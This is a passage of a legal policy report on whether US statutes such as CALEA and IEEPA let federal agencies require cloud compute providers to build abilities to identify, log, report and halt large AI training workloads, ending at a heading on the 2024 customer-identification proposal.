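# US Legal Authority for Requiring Cloud Compute Providers to Build Oversight Capabilities

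## Capability duties, cloud providers and where federal agencies get their power

Training a large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes more processing power than most developers own, so many rent it over a network from cloud compute providers. US rules call this product infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that governments could use these providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they already fight money laundering through banks, which keep records, check identities and act to stop illicit transfers. US officials have moved unevenly in that direction since 2021.

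Providers can do some of this work with the records they already keep for billing. Other parts require new systems, and it is unclear whether Congress has given any federal agency the power to order providers to build them. The possible sources of that power are statutes Congress wrote for other purposes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President control transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President direct and survey industry for national defense, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) supports most current controls on the export of AI chips. The closest American precedent for requiring companies to build a capability is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps.

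### What a capability duty is

A capability duty is a legal obligation to build and keep a technical ability in advance of any request to use it. Under CALEA (*47 USC 1002*), for example, a carrier "shall ensure" that its equipment, facilities or services "are capable of" isolating a subscriber's communications for the government when it has a court order or other lawful authorization. A carrier without that ability breaks the law even if the police never ask for a wiretap. The government still needs that authorization before it can listen.

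A duty of this kind is easy to confuse with other things governments ask of companies. Suppose a start-up called Alder rents twenty thousand AI chips from a provider for three months to train a model.

An investigator can subpoena the provider for its records on Alder, and the provider hands over what it has, such as invoices and contact details. If the provider never recorded how Alder used the chips, it has no usage records to hand over, and the subpoena does not require it to have kept any. Microsoft's cloud business, for example, responds only to requests made through a valid legal process, such as a subpoena or court order, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025).

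A survey is broader but less demanding. The Commerce Department could send every provider a one-time questionnaire about its largest customers in the past year. Alder would be one entry in one provider's reply, and the provider would have nothing more to do after answering. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for the compute rules discussed here, has long surveyed defense-related industries. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI describes those surveys as snapshots of an industry and considers a demand for reports on an indefinitely "ongoing basis" unusual by comparison.

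The government might also forbid the provider to serve Alder at all, or to serve it without a license. Export law does this with the Entity List, which names people and companies that exporters may not supply with controlled items without a license. A ban puts pressure on the provider to build some screening, since it has to identify Alder to turn it away. But the provider breaks the law only if it serves Alder, so a provider that screened nobody and happened never to deal with Alder would have committed no offense.

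Under a capability duty, the provider would have needed ways to identify Alder, log what it ran, and perhaps shut it down. These would have had to be working before Alder opened its account and remain in place after it left.

In practice, these categories overlap. A standing order to report every large training run (the computation that produces an AI model, measured in total arithmetic operations) need not mention building anything, but a provider cannot reliably comply without some way to detect such runs. How much the provider must build depends on the order's wording. The rule BIS proposed for cloud providers in January 2024 would have required a provider to report a qualifying run by a foreign customer when it knew of one. Lu reads the proposal as not requiring providers to search for such runs.

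### What a provider can see and control

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account, which machines the customer is using, for how long, and how hard the machines are working. Heim and colleagues concluded that this is probably enough to tell whether a large job is training a model and to estimate how much computation it has used. The provider usually cannot see what the model is learning or from what data, and Lu found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their material so that even the provider cannot read it. Providers routinely cut off customers' accounts, but they cannot block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Each provider also sees only the work done on its own machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others,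 and no single provider's records would then show the whole job.

### From statute to rule

Federal agencies have no general power to give orders to companies. They have only the powers that Congress delegates by statute. Sometimes Congress delegates power directly to an agency. CALEA, for example, lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set technical standards "by rule" if someone petitions it because industry standards are missing or deficient. Other statutes delegate power to the President, who then delegates it to agencies. The Commerce Department received the DPA's power to collect information this way.

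An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to the officials who run the agencies. The President can use one to tell the Secretary of Commerce how to exercise a power that the President or the Secretary already holds, but the order does not expand that power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an order can get its legal effect from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the President's own powers, or from a delegation by Congress. Congress normally delegates beforehand, but it can also ratify an order afterwards by passing a statute. In rare circumstances, its inaction can count as ratification.

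The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* quotes Justice Hugo Black's statement that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The Court found it in neither. A President who ordered cloud providers to install shutdown systems without citing a statute would meet the same objection, because that order would also tell private companies how to run their property. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 sought to have providers report certain training runs by foreign customers, and its legal force likewise depended on the statutes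 behind it.

Most binding detail comes from agency rules, also called regulations. Agencies use them to implement statutes and set specific requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2011). Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments. According to the Office of the Federal Register, the agency must state its legal basis and respond to the comments in the final rule, which generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. Major rules must wait at least 60 days. The White House budget office reviews significant rules from most agencies during this process, and agencies must submit most final rules to Congress, which can pass a resolution to overturn them.

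A proposed rule is not binding, so a provider that ignored BIS's proposal of January 2024 would not have broken the law by doing so. An interim final rule, by contrast, takes effect at once, with public comment afterwards. Training slides from the Federal Depository Library Program list emergency and "good cause" as grounds for a rule to take effect on the day of publication. BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to AI chips in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on publication, on November 19, and comments stay open for 60 days after that. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". Under Executive Order 14434, US agencies now use "super intelligence" to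 mean artificial intelligence in official documents.

These instruments also differ in how easily a later government can undo them. A president can revoke an executive order alone, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. An agency generally has to go through rulemaking again to withdraw a final rule, and only Congress can repeal a statute.

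### The example duty

The Institute for Law & AI surveyed more than a dozen existing powers and declined to estimate whether the use of any of them would survive a lawsuit, because the outcome would depend too heavily on the details of how the government used it. One way round the difficulty is to fix the details. Imagine, then, that BIS publishes a final rule under which every cloud compute provider operating in the United States must be able to do the following:

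1. Identify: verify the legal identity of any customer, American or foreign, who rents more than 1,000 advanced AI chips, and of anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of that customer.
2. Record: log the customer, machines, dates and estimated number of operations for each large workload, and keep the log until two years after the account closes.
3. Report: notify BIS within seven days when a customer begins a training run that the provider expects to exceed 10²⁶ operations.
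4. Stop: halt a specified workload within one hour of receiving a lawful order.

The ownership share and the two-year period follow the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), the January proposal mentioned earlier. The reporting threshold is ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The other figures are invented, and the analysis depends little on them. Like CALEA, the hypothetical rule requires a result and lets the company decide how to engineer it.

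Including American customers matters far more. Under the 2024 proposal, an account would be exempt once the provider had verified that the customer and all its owners were US persons. That would exempt OpenAI or Anthropic when renting capacity in the United States. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend record keeping to domestic customers at the frontier of AI development so that it could identify domestic risks. A duty that excluded those customers would be a weak way to oversee large AI workloads.

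Engineering is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In 2024, Heim and colleagues rated record keeping and account cut-off as highly feasible, and identity checks as likely feasible for large-scale computing customers. Two years later, Ansari classed providers' billing and hardware records as immediately usable for monitoring. Reporting is less certain to work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Providers can feasibly carry out a stop order if it names a customer or a job. As of 2024, they could not carry out an order to stop "the dangerous model" wherever it was running without reading customers' code or data.

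### Four questions for each legal source

Whether a statute allows an order to build something depends largely on its wording. CALEA's "shall ensure" and "capable of" plainly cover construction. Section 705 of the DPA authorizes the President to "obtain information", which fits the reporting part of the example duty well but barely fits the stopping part. A statute may well support one part of the duty but not another, so each of the four parts needs a separate answer.

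Several of the candidate powers depend on a foreign element, such as a foreign customer or an export, so they are hardest to apply to an American company that trains a model in the United States for American users. Rules about customers also cannot reach a developer that trains on its own machines, because it has no outside provider to identify or report it. Heim and colleagues would cover this in-house computing, so that a company could not escape the rules by declining to call itself a customer. The example duty does not cover it, because that duty applies only to companies that rent out processing power.

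An emergency power lasts only while the emergency continues, and some statutes have a sunset date, when they expire unless Congress renews them. How long a power lasts matters more for a capability duty than for a subpoena or a survey, because a company has to pay to build the system and then maintain it for years. A provider that expects the obligation to lapse has good reason to build as little as it can.

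Someone has to administer and enforce a capability duty, which means deciding what counts as adequate identification, granting extensions, inspecting the systems and penalizing providers that don't comply. A statute may let an agency demand reports without giving it the staff, the penalties or the authority to set standards that a permanent technical obligation requires.

The events that bear on these questions span three decades, most of them since 2021.

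| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Congress enacts CALEA. |
| 2005 | The FCC extends CALEA to broadband internet access and interconnected internet telephone services. |
| 2021 | President Trump signs Executive Order 13984, which directs the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. |
| 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which adds the reporting of large training runs. |
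| January 2024 | BIS proposes the customer-identification rule for cloud providers. |
| September 2024 | BIS proposes regular reports, under the DPA, from developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters. |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| February 2026 | The Supreme Court holds in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. |
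| November 2026 | BIS issues its interim final rule on remote access to AI chips. |

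## CALEA: a capability duty written into statute and administered by the FCC

CALEA imposed on telephone companies the kind of duty that the example would impose on cloud compute providers. On the older telephone network, police with a court order could tap a line by finding the copper wire that ran into the suspect's home. Digital and wireless equipment made this much harder, and officials worried they would be unable to carry out court-approved wiretaps. The U.S. Congress responded by passing the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994). CALEA did not add to the government's power to listen in, which still comes from wiretap statutes of 1968 and 1978.

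### What Congress told carriers to build

Section 103(a) requires a carrier's equipment, facilities or services to be capable of:

1. isolating one subscriber's communications and letting the government intercept them, normally in real time, without capturing anyone else's;
2. isolating "call-identifying information", meaning the dialing or signaling data that show where a communication came from and where it went, if the carrier can reasonably get it;
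3. delivering both in a format that the government can transmit to its own premises;
4. doing all of this unobtrusively, with as little interference as possible to the subscriber's service, while protecting communications that the order does not cover.

Section 103(b) bars law enforcement agencies from requiring a specific design or prohibiting any equipment, service or feature. The FBI therefore cannot stop a telephone company from launching a service that is hard to tap, although the company must still make it tappable. A carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt the communication.

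Congress also addressed capacity in Section 104, which required the Attorney General to estimate, within a year, how many wiretaps and call traces agencies might need to run at the same time in each area. Carriers then had at least three years to build capacity for that number. The example duty includes no such estimate, and a provider would reasonably want to know whether it might have to halt one workload or fifty within the hour.

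Congress itself imposed the duty to build, rather than leaving that decision to an agency, and gave carriers four years to prepare. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, section 103 took effect in October 1998, together with section 105, which governs the security of the wiretap systems. Under section 105, a wiretap inside a carrier's switching premises can be activated only with lawful authorization and action by one of the carrier's own employees, so investigators cannot turn it on by themselves.

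### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Congress divided the work of running CALEA.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| FCC | Writes rules to implement the act; decides whether new kinds of service count as carriers; can exempt classes of carriers after consulting the Attorney General; decides petitions about standards, extra time and costs |
| Attorney General | Estimates how many simultaneous wiretaps carriers must handle; consults industry on standards; decides whether the government will pay for changes; sues carriers that do not comply |
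| Courts | Authorize the wiretaps; order carriers to comply with CALEA; impose daily penalties |
| Carriers | Build and maintain the capability; file security plans with the FCC; activate each wiretap |

Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows a published standard counts as compliant unless the FCC sets a different one in response to a petition. The U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2005 compilation) authorized $500 million that the government could use to pay for modifying equipment installed by January 1, 1995, but carriers generally bear the cost for newer equipment.

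CALEA is enforced mainly through the courts. A judge who has authorized a wiretap and finds that the carrier has not complied with CALEA can order it to comply at once. The Attorney General can also sue in a federal district court without waiting for a wiretap to fail. Either court may impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues after it issues the order, or after a later date that it chooses. The penalty therefore does not cover violations before the order.

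Before issuing such an order, the court must find that investigators had no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities. It must also find that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. The carrier then gets a reasonable period to comply.

A penalty on the 1994 scale would give a cloud provider little financial reason to obey an order to stop a job run by Alder, the start-up in the earlier example. A full year of noncompliance would cost the provider at most $3.65 million. If it charged Alder just one dollar an hour for each of its twenty thousand chips, it would take in $480,000 a day.

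The FCC has a separate way to enforce CALEA. Section 229 of the Communications Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act compliance* (2002), directs the agency to write the rules needed to implement CALEA and treats a violation of them like a violation of the FCC's other rules. The agency concluded in 2006 that it could take enforcement action itself, in addition to the courts. The Supreme Court has since upheld the FCC's general power to impose fines, according to Law360's *Justices Back FCC's Power To Impose Fines*. That case concerned nearly $200 million in penalties against the three biggest wireless carriers for failing to protect customers' privacy. It did not involve wiretaps, but an FCC fine for breaking a CALEA rule would draw on similar powers and could be far larger than $10,000 a day.

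A carrier must file a security plan with the FCC before it begins service and refile within 90 days of a merger or a change in its procedures. The plan describes how the carrier complies and gives contact details, which the FCC shares with the FBI. A carrier may build its own system, buy one from an equipment maker or hire an outside company to handle wiretaps, but it remains responsible if the contractor falls short.

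### How the FCC extended CALEA to the internet

The duty to build is explicit. The list of companies that owe it has proved much easier to dispute.

CALEA applies to a "telecommunications carrier", which ordinarily means a company that transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire". A common carrier offers its service to the public at large. Under the definition's replacement clause, the FCC can also treat another provider of switching or transmission as a carrier if it finds that the service has taken the place of a "substantial portion" of local telephone service, and that treating the provider as a carrier would serve the public interest. The definition excludes companies "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services", which offer a capability for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications".

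In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband internet access and internet telephony. The FCC had never used the replacement clause. After taking comments, it found in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) that both services met the clause's conditions.

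Some commenters argued that by "switching" Congress in 1994 had meant the circuit switches of the telephone network. The FCC disagreed and interpreted the term to include routers and other equipment that directs data packets to their destinations. It reasoned that if "switching" meant only the technology of 1994, the clause could hardly cover the advanced digital services for which Congress had written the act.

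The FCC used a functional test to decide whether a service replaced a substantial portion of telephone service. It asked whether the service replaced a significant part of what an individual subscriber used to get from a telephone line. Some commenters thought the service first had to be in widespread use, but the FCC did not require that. In 1994 a telephone line carried voice calls and gave access to other services, including the internet by dial-up modem. Internet telephony had since replaced the calls, and broadband had replaced the dial-up connection.

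In assessing the public interest, the FCC considered competition and new technology, but relied heavily on public safety and national security. It argued that criminals and terrorists should not be able to avoid surveillance by moving from dial-up to broadband. Covering every broadband provider would also keep any one provider from gaining an advantage by being harder to tap.

The information-services exclusion was the main obstacle, because the FCC had already classified cable broadband as an information service under the Communications Act, as amended in 1996. That classification, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Brand X* in 2005, exempted broadband from many of the rules for telephone companies. The FCC had to explain why a service that was wholly an information service under the Communications Act was partly a telephone service under CALEA, although the two statutes defined "information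 service" almost identically.

The FCC based its answer on the words "insofar as", which it read to mean that a single service could have an excluded part and a covered part. This reading had some support in a 1994 House committee report, under which CALEA covered the transmission of an email but not its storage. The FCC also argued that the exclusion could not be as broad as the one in the Communications Act, because the replacement clause would then cover little.

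The order had limits that matter for cloud computing. It did not extend CALEA to a broadband company's email storage or web hosting. It also excluded private networks, although the FCC said CALEA would cover the facilities that connect them to the public internet. Establishments that buy internet access and offer it to their own customers did not become carriers. Among internet telephony services, the order covered only "interconnected" ones, which can both place calls to the ordinary telephone network and receive calls from it.

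The newly covered companies had 18 months to comply, much less than the four years Congress had given telephone carriers. A follow-up order, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), confirmed a single deadline of May 14, 2007. Standards for newer kinds of broadband did not yet exist, but the FCC declined to write them or to link the deadline to their completion. It expected some carriers to comply by using software or probes placed around their networks. CALEA's extension provision offered them little help, because the FCC read it as covering only equipment deployed before October 1998.

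### The court divides

Universities and other groups, led by the American Council on Education, challenged the 2005 order. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, upheld it 2–1 in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006).

Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, applied the rule from *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. He found support for the FCC's reading in three differences between CALEA and the 1996 law. CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, while the 1996 law excludes those services altogether. CALEA also has a replacement clause, which the 1996 law lacks. Finally, CALEA's purpose is law enforcement, while Congress wrote the 1996 law largely to loosen regulation.

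The challengers had a good reply, because CALEA defines an information service as one offered "via telecommunications", which seems to make the transmission part of the excluded service. The majority held that a court could not reject the FCC's reasonable reading for "an alternatively plausible (or an even better) one", and did not try to show that the challengers' reading was wrong. It also called the universities' fears about private networks premature, since the order expressly excluded such networks.

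Judge Harry Edwards dissented on broadband. He argued that if the FCC could always separate the transmission from the rest of an information service, the exclusion would cover nothing. He called the agency's account of Congress's intent "utter gobbledygook". The FCC might well be right that police needed access to broadband, he wrote, but it would have to ask Congress for a new statute. He did not object to the FCC's position on internet telephony, which plainly replaced telephone calls.

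Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's primary sponsor, agreed with Edwards. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reports his objection that Congress had designed the act for the telephone network of its day and that the court was stretching it to cover the internet. A sponsor's view twelve years later is weak evidence of what Congress enacted, and the 1994 committee report supports both readings. It stated that internet service providers were not subject to CALEA, but it also placed the transmission of email within the act.

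### The same case after Loper Bright

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its statutory powers. They must still respect powers that Congress has delegated, according to passages quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Loper Bright Relentless Summary* (2024). *After Chevron*, an analysis on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024), adds that courts still owe significant deference to agencies' fact-finding and discretionary decisions.

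*Loper Bright* would affect some parts of the FCC's argument in the 2006 case much more than others. The replacement clause applies if "the Commission finds" that a service replaces a substantial portion of telephone service and that covering it is in the public interest. Because Congress expressly gave those judgments to the FCC, a court today would probably still leave the agency considerable room to judge how consumers use broadband and whether public safety favors covering it.

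By contrast, nothing in CALEA gives the FCC the final word on the meaning of "information services", so a court would have to choose the better reading. The FCC might still win on the majority's textual points, especially the one about "insofar as". But showing that the FCC's view is reasonable would no longer be enough to answer the argument about "via telecommunications", and the court would not start by favoring the FCC's reading over Edwards's. The FCC would also find it harder to defend giving nearly identical definitions different meanings, although the differences between the two statutes would still help it.

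Broadband providers are unlikely to escape CALEA on this basis. The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, so the 2006 ruling remains precedent. The change matters more if the FCC tries to extend CALEA to a new industry, because it would have to persuade a court that its reading of the statute is the best one. The FCC could also face the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic or political significance.

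### A network-security duty that lasted ten months

The more recent dispute concerned what existing carriers must do. In September 2024, news emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, had broken into at least eight American communications companies. On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC adopted a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what it thinks the law already requires. The FCC did not invite public comment beforehand, and the ruling took effect immediately.

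The ruling relied on section 105, which requires a carrier to ensure that wiretaps happen only with lawful authorization. The FCC reasoned that a carrier must therefore prevent every unauthorized interception, including by foreign hackers. It added that carriers were unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions across the company, such as changing default passwords, using multifactor authentication and fixing known flaws. The practical argument was sensible, because hackers who get into a carrier's office computers may be able to reach its switches. But the FCC had turned a provision about who may activate a wiretap into a general duty to secure a network.

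Three carrier trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider the ruling, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, opposed the request. In November 2025, under new leadership, the FCC rescinded the ruling. Its order, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), published in the *Federal Register* in December, called the earlier reading of CALEA unlawful.

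The FCC now said that its predecessors had ignored the phrase "effected within its switching premises", which confines section 105 to one part of the network. It also said that "interception" means capturing communications in transit, whereas many of the required precautions also protect stored data. Finally, it held that it could write and enforce rules but could not directly enforce its own view of section 105, because CALEA appeared to leave enforcement of the statute itself to the courts.

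The objection about switching premises is strong because those words are in the statute and the January ruling gave them little effect. The argument about enforcement is narrow because it leaves the FCC free to punish breaches of its CALEA rules, and the agency wrote the section 103 capabilities into those rules in 2006. The order also rested on policy. The new majority preferred voluntary cooperation with carriers to a standard it considered vague and inflexible. The carriers had promised faster security updates and more sharing of threat information.

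Brendan Carr had dissented from the January ruling as a commissioner and was chairman by the time of the rescission. Between the two decisions, no court ruled on section 105 and Congress did not change it. The FCC read the same sentence in two incompatible ways within ten months, in large part because its leadership had changed. Neither reading affected the duty to build wiretap capability, because Congress had spelled out that duty in section 103.

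### Could CALEA reach a company that rents AI chips?

Before applying CALEA to the provider that rents Alder its chips, the FCC would have to show that the provider is a carrier.

The ordinary definition does not fit the provider. Alder is paying for computation, although the provider also moves data when Alder uploads its training material and downloads the finished model. Separate internet carriers often transport that data to and from the site, and CALEA already covers their transmission services. A provider that chooses its large customers and negotiates a contract with each also doesn't much resemble a common carrier.

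The FCC would therefore have to rely on the replacement clause. It could plausibly argue that cloud providers meet the clause's "switching or transmission" requirement, because thousands of AI chips working on one model constantly exchange data through network switches, and the 2005 order interpreted switching broadly. But most of this traffic never leaves the provider's site, and CALEA exempts equipment that supports switching for private networks. A cautious version of the argument would therefore cover only the connection between the data center and the public internet.

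The requirement that the service replace local telephone service is much harder to meet. In 1994 a researcher could dial into a distant supercomputer by modem. The telephone line carried the data, and the supercomputer did the calculations. Broadband has since replaced the telephone line, while rented AI chips have replaced the supercomputer, which was never part of local telephone service. Even under the FCC's generous functional test, a service must replace something subscribers used to get from the telephone company, and they never got large-scale computation from it.

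National security might well satisfy the public-interest condition, but the FCC must meet every condition in the clause. Deference to its fact-finding would not help much, because the agency would be claiming that a service replaces something it does not resemble.

The information-services exclusion would probably defeat the attempt even if the FCC got past all of this. A company that rents out chips over a network offers customers a capability for "generating", "transforming" and "processing" information, all of which are words in the statutory definition of an information service. Congress excluded such services twice, in the definition of a carrier and in section 103(b). The closest service that the FCC considered in 2005 was web hosting, in which customers also use someone else's computers remotely. The FCC said that web hosting was outside CALEA, and the D.C. Circuit quoted that statement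 when it stressed that the exclusion still had force.

If a cloud provider also ran an interconnected internet telephone service, the exclusion would not cover that service, and the provider would be a carrier for it. The words "insofar as" would keep the duty from extending to the provider's AI chips.

Renting out chips does not meet CALEA's definition of a carrier, so the statute would not cover it even if it fell outside the exclusion. Edwards observed in his dissent that if the FCC treats email storage as separate from transmission, storage no longer happens "via telecommunications" and may fall outside the exclusion. The same could be true of computation, though Edwards meant this as proof that the FCC's approach was absurd.

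Winning the argument would bring the FCC little of what the example duty requires, because section 103 is about intercepting communications:

- Identify: the provider would have to isolate data about the origin and destination of Alder's communications. It would not have to verify Alder's legal identity or find out who owns it.
- Record: the FCC's rules require carriers to keep records of wiretaps. They would not require a log of the machines Alder used or the number of operations it ran.
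- Report: CALEA contains no duty to tell the government when a customer starts a large job. Investigators would need lawful authorization before they could intercept anything, and if Alder had encrypted its data with its own key, the provider would not have to decrypt it.
- Stop: CALEA has no shutdown requirement. Section 103(a) points in the opposite direction, since it tells carriers to interfere as little as possible with the subscriber's service.

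Even if the FCC won the difficult case for requiring a provider to enable a tap on the data going into and out of a training run, it could not require the provider to count the run's operations or end the run.

### CALEA's model on the four questions

CALEA is much more useful as a model than as a source of authority over cloud providers. It authorizes a requirement to build as clearly as a statute can, because Congress itself wrote the duty and defined it by what equipment must be able to do. The FCC has had to defend its view of which companies are carriers, but it has never had to argue that a power to collect information or restrict a transaction includes a power to require companies to build something.

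CALEA's approach also covers domestic activity. A carrier must be able to intercept an American subscriber's calls as readily as a foreigner's, and the duty does not depend on an export or a declared emergency. Its weakness is that it exempts private networks. Like the example duty, a compute statute with a similar exemption would not cover a developer that trains models on its own machines.

CALEA has no sunset provision. Congress authorized funding for fiscal years 1995 to 1998, but the duty continued afterward. A carrier buying equipment today has little reason to expect the obligation to lapse before the equipment wears out.

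CALEA's administrative system is thorough but slow. It has an agency to write rules, procedures for disputes about standards and cost, and courts to enforce the result. Yet thirty-eight months passed between the Justice Department's petition on broadband and the compliance deadline for providers, even though the government won at every stage. A delay that long would be a serious weakness in a duty meant to keep up with AI training. The penalties would also need to be reconsidered, because $10,000 a day is trivial for a company that rents out AI chips by the thousand.

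## Emergency economic powers and the customer-identification rule for cloud providers

CALEA does not cover companies that rent out AI chips, because they are not carriers. IEEPA applies to any person or property under US jurisdiction, regardless of industry, so it covers cloud providers. It requires that the threat come from abroad and that the transaction involve a foreign interest. BIS relied on IEEPA when it proposed the customer-identification rule, often called the know-your-customer rule, in January 2024.

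### When the President can use IEEPA

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, and presidents have used it mainly for economic sanctions. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the President must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes in whole or substantial part from abroad. The President must then declare a national emergency, and can use IEEPA's powers only to "deal with" that threat.

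The last condition limits the purposes of a cloud rule. If the emergency concerns foreign hacking, identity checks on foreigners who rent servers clearly address it. A duty to report large training runs addresses it only if the resulting models might help hackers. Officials worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to rely on a different emergency, which would also have to concern a largely foreign threat.

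Section 1702(a)(1)(B), reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 1702*, lets the President investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit certain dealings in property, or block them while an investigation is pending. The dealings include holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting the property, and "transactions involving" it. Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing, which combine to make 99 possible actions.

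All 99 apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A foreign company that rents AI chips from an American provider has a contractual right to use them and usually owns the data it uploads, so its contract very probably qualifies. The provider's own building, chips and software do not qualify merely because some of its customers are foreign.

Section 1702(a)(2) adds a separate power over information. When using the main powers, the President can require "any person" to keep a full record of a covered transaction and to report on it "before, during, or after" its completion. The President can also demand records and reports "otherwise necessary to enforce" the main powers. This is a much clearer basis for requiring logs and reports than the word "regulate", but it applies only if the government has a main power to use.

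IEEPA also protects providers that follow an order. Under section 1702(a)(3), compliance discharges the provider's obligations to the extent of the order, and nobody is liable for acting in good faith under the statute. If the government ordered a provider to halt a foreign customer's job, the customer could not easily sue the provider for breach of contract.

### What the exceptions protect

Section 1702(b) bars the President from regulating or prohibiting four subjects, "directly or indirectly". Two of them, humanitarian donations and ordinary travel, have little to do with cloud computing. A third covers personal communications that transfer nothing of value. This exception would rarely help a customer training a large model, because renting thousands of chips is a commercial transaction. It could, however, protect someone who used a cloud service to host a messaging app.

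The exception for "information or informational materials" is more troublesome. It covers imports and exports in any format, and its examples include publications, photographs and compact disks. A foreign customer could argue that the text it uploads for training and the finished model it downloads are both information, and that halting the training job indirectly regulates them. The government would reply that it was regulating the rental of processing power. It could also cite a carve-out for materials already under US export controls on certain grounds, including national security.

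In December 2020, in *TikTok v. Trump*, a federal judge in Washington blocked Commerce Department restrictions that would have barred American companies from providing internet hosting to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The judge found that the restrictions probably exceeded IEEPA's limits on regulating informational materials and personal communications. The comparison with a training run is not close, because TikTok carries its users' videos and messages while a training run is mostly private computation. The precedent is a bigger problem for an order to stop a workload than for an identity check, because an identity check leaves the customer free to send and receive whatever it likes.

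### An emergency renewed every year

The cloud rule relies on a national emergency that President Obama declared on April 1, 2015, over malicious cyber activity by people largely outside the United States. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. President Biden renewed this one in March 2024 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). President Trump renewed it in 2025 and again in March 2026, so it now runs until April 2027. The latest notice (Federal Register, 2026) lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps presidents have taken under the emergency.

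A duty that rests on one of these emergencies can last despite annual expiry, because presidents rarely let them lapse quickly. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Learning Resources* that dozens were still in force, including the first declared under IEEPA, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by enacting a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so it normally needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

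A provider deciding how much to spend on compliance has more reason to worry that an executive order will be revoked than that the cyber emergency will lapse. The next president revoked Executive Order 14110, while the emergency has continued through three changes of president.

### How the customer-identification rule took shape

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, to address a foreign hacking problem that had little to do with AI. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and attack critical infrastructure, then quickly moving to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might not know who their customers were, so investigators had little to subpoena.

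The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. It also called for "special measures", which would let the Secretary restrict accounts linked to foreign hacking. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. It learned that the data providers collected varied, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Many commenters supported record keeping. Some doubted that identity checks would work, because they expected skilled hackers to evade them.

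In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require US cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that might be useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". This wording connects the training runs to the national emergency declared in 2015. The order also required US providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers and report qualifying runs.

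BIS put the requirements of both orders into a single proposal, which it published on January 29, 2024. Comments closed three months later.

### What the proposal required

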